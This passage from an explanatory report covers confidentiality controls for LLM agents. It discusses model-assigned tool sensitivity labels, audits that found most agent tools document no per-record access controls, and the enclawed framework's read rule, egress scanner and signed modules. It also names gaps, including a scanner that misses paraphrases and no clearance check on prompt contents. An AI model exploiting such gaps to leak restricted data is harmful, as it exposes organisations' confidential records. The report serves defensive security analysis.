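If both labellers had marked half the tools as private, a kappa of 0.87 would mean that they disagreed on about five of the 80, though kappa is not itself an error rate. Agreement was lowest on sensitivity, which requires judging consequences. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, while the annotators chose "moderate" because the tool could lead users to phishing sites. Ji and colleagues conclude that developers can adopt most of the model's labels but that a person should review them.

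That is practical for 80 tools, each of which needs labelling only once. An agent that searches the web may read thousands of new pages, and nobody can review each one before the model sees it. Small error rates then add up. Suppose an automatic labeller misses 1% of restricted pages, the misses are independent, and the alloy assistant's searches return 200 restricted pages in a year. The chance that at least one gets through is

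1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The experiment also doesn't show how often a model would mislabel pages by subject. Ji and colleagues labelled tools from their descriptions, and each tool kept the same label whatever it returned. A search tool that returns both alloy data and purchasing advice would have one label for both.

### Access controls in existing tools

A firm could avoid some of this labelling if its tools already controlled access to individual records. It could give the alloy assistant its own account, without permission to open purchasing documents. The tool would then withhold the guide from the agent program, so the firm would not need to label the guide to keep it from the model.

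Many tools may not support this. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 4,626 tools that give agents access to files, databases or search indexes, looking for controls on particular documents, rows or fields, or rules that depend on the user, role or organisation. For 2,600 of the tools (56.2%), the documentation described neither. An API key that opened the whole tool did not count as a control.

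The researchers point out that the controls may exist without being documented, so they also inspected the code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. They found no such controls in 560 of them (76.2%), though a service behind a plugin may enforce its own restrictions. A language model or coding agent did the checking in both audits, so some classifications may be wrong.

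If a tool has only one level of access, the materials firm would have to filter the results itself or give the assistant a copy of the database without the restricted records. Finer controls help only if the assistant has its own account, because an assistant that uses an engineer's login can read whatever the engineer can.

### A framework built on confidentiality

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) starts from confidentiality instead of prompt injection. The framework is meant for regulated work such as healthcare, finance and defence, and adds security controls to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects chat apps to language models. Metere chose Bell-LaPadula as the main security model because disclosure is the greatest risk in these settings, and left Biba's integrity rules to future work.

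Each label has a numerical rank and a set of compartments (the categories described earlier), and reads follow the usual Bell-LaPadula rule. An organisation can define its own ranks or choose ready-made ones. The healthcare ranks, for example, run from public documents through ordinary and then sensitive health information to embargoed research.

The read rule is of a kind that could limit what a model may learn, but enclawed doesn't apply it to the model. The reader in its threat model is the human user, who Metere assumes holds the highest clearance that applies in the organisation. The code includes a `canRead` function that makes the comparison, but enclawed has no system for establishing who is reading, so each organisation has to connect its own and assign a clearance to every session.

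The protections Metere describes mostly control what leaves the system and which software may run in it. In its strict mode, enclawed blocks network connections to unapproved addresses and loads only modules with an approved digital signature. It is designed to run language models on the organisation's own machines so that no outside provider receives the data, but a local model can still read whatever the assistant puts in its prompt.

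Another component scans outgoing text for patterns such as classification markings, cloud access keys and credit card numbers. Metere calls this scanner a backstop because it can't detect paraphrases. It might catch a page of the purchase guide with "RESTRICTED" printed at the top, but would miss a sentence explaining that large orders need a director's signature.

The framework attaches a clearance to software modules, including those that supply language models. In Metere's sample file, the module for Ollama, a program that runs models locally, has the clearance "internal". When enclawed loads a module, it checks that the signer had authority to approve that clearance and that the module meets any minimum set by the program loading it. A hospital could use this to keep an unapproved model out of a system that handles patient records. But the paper describes no check after loading that compares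 the module's clearance with the documents in a prompt.

The software comes with 356 tests, all of which pass. They cover attacks such as forged signatures, altered logs and attempts to get around the network block, but Metere doesn't list a test in which a model with a low clearance tries to read a restricted document. To limit what the model can learn, an organisation would have to give the model's session its own clearance and call `canRead` on every document and tool output before adding it to the prompt.
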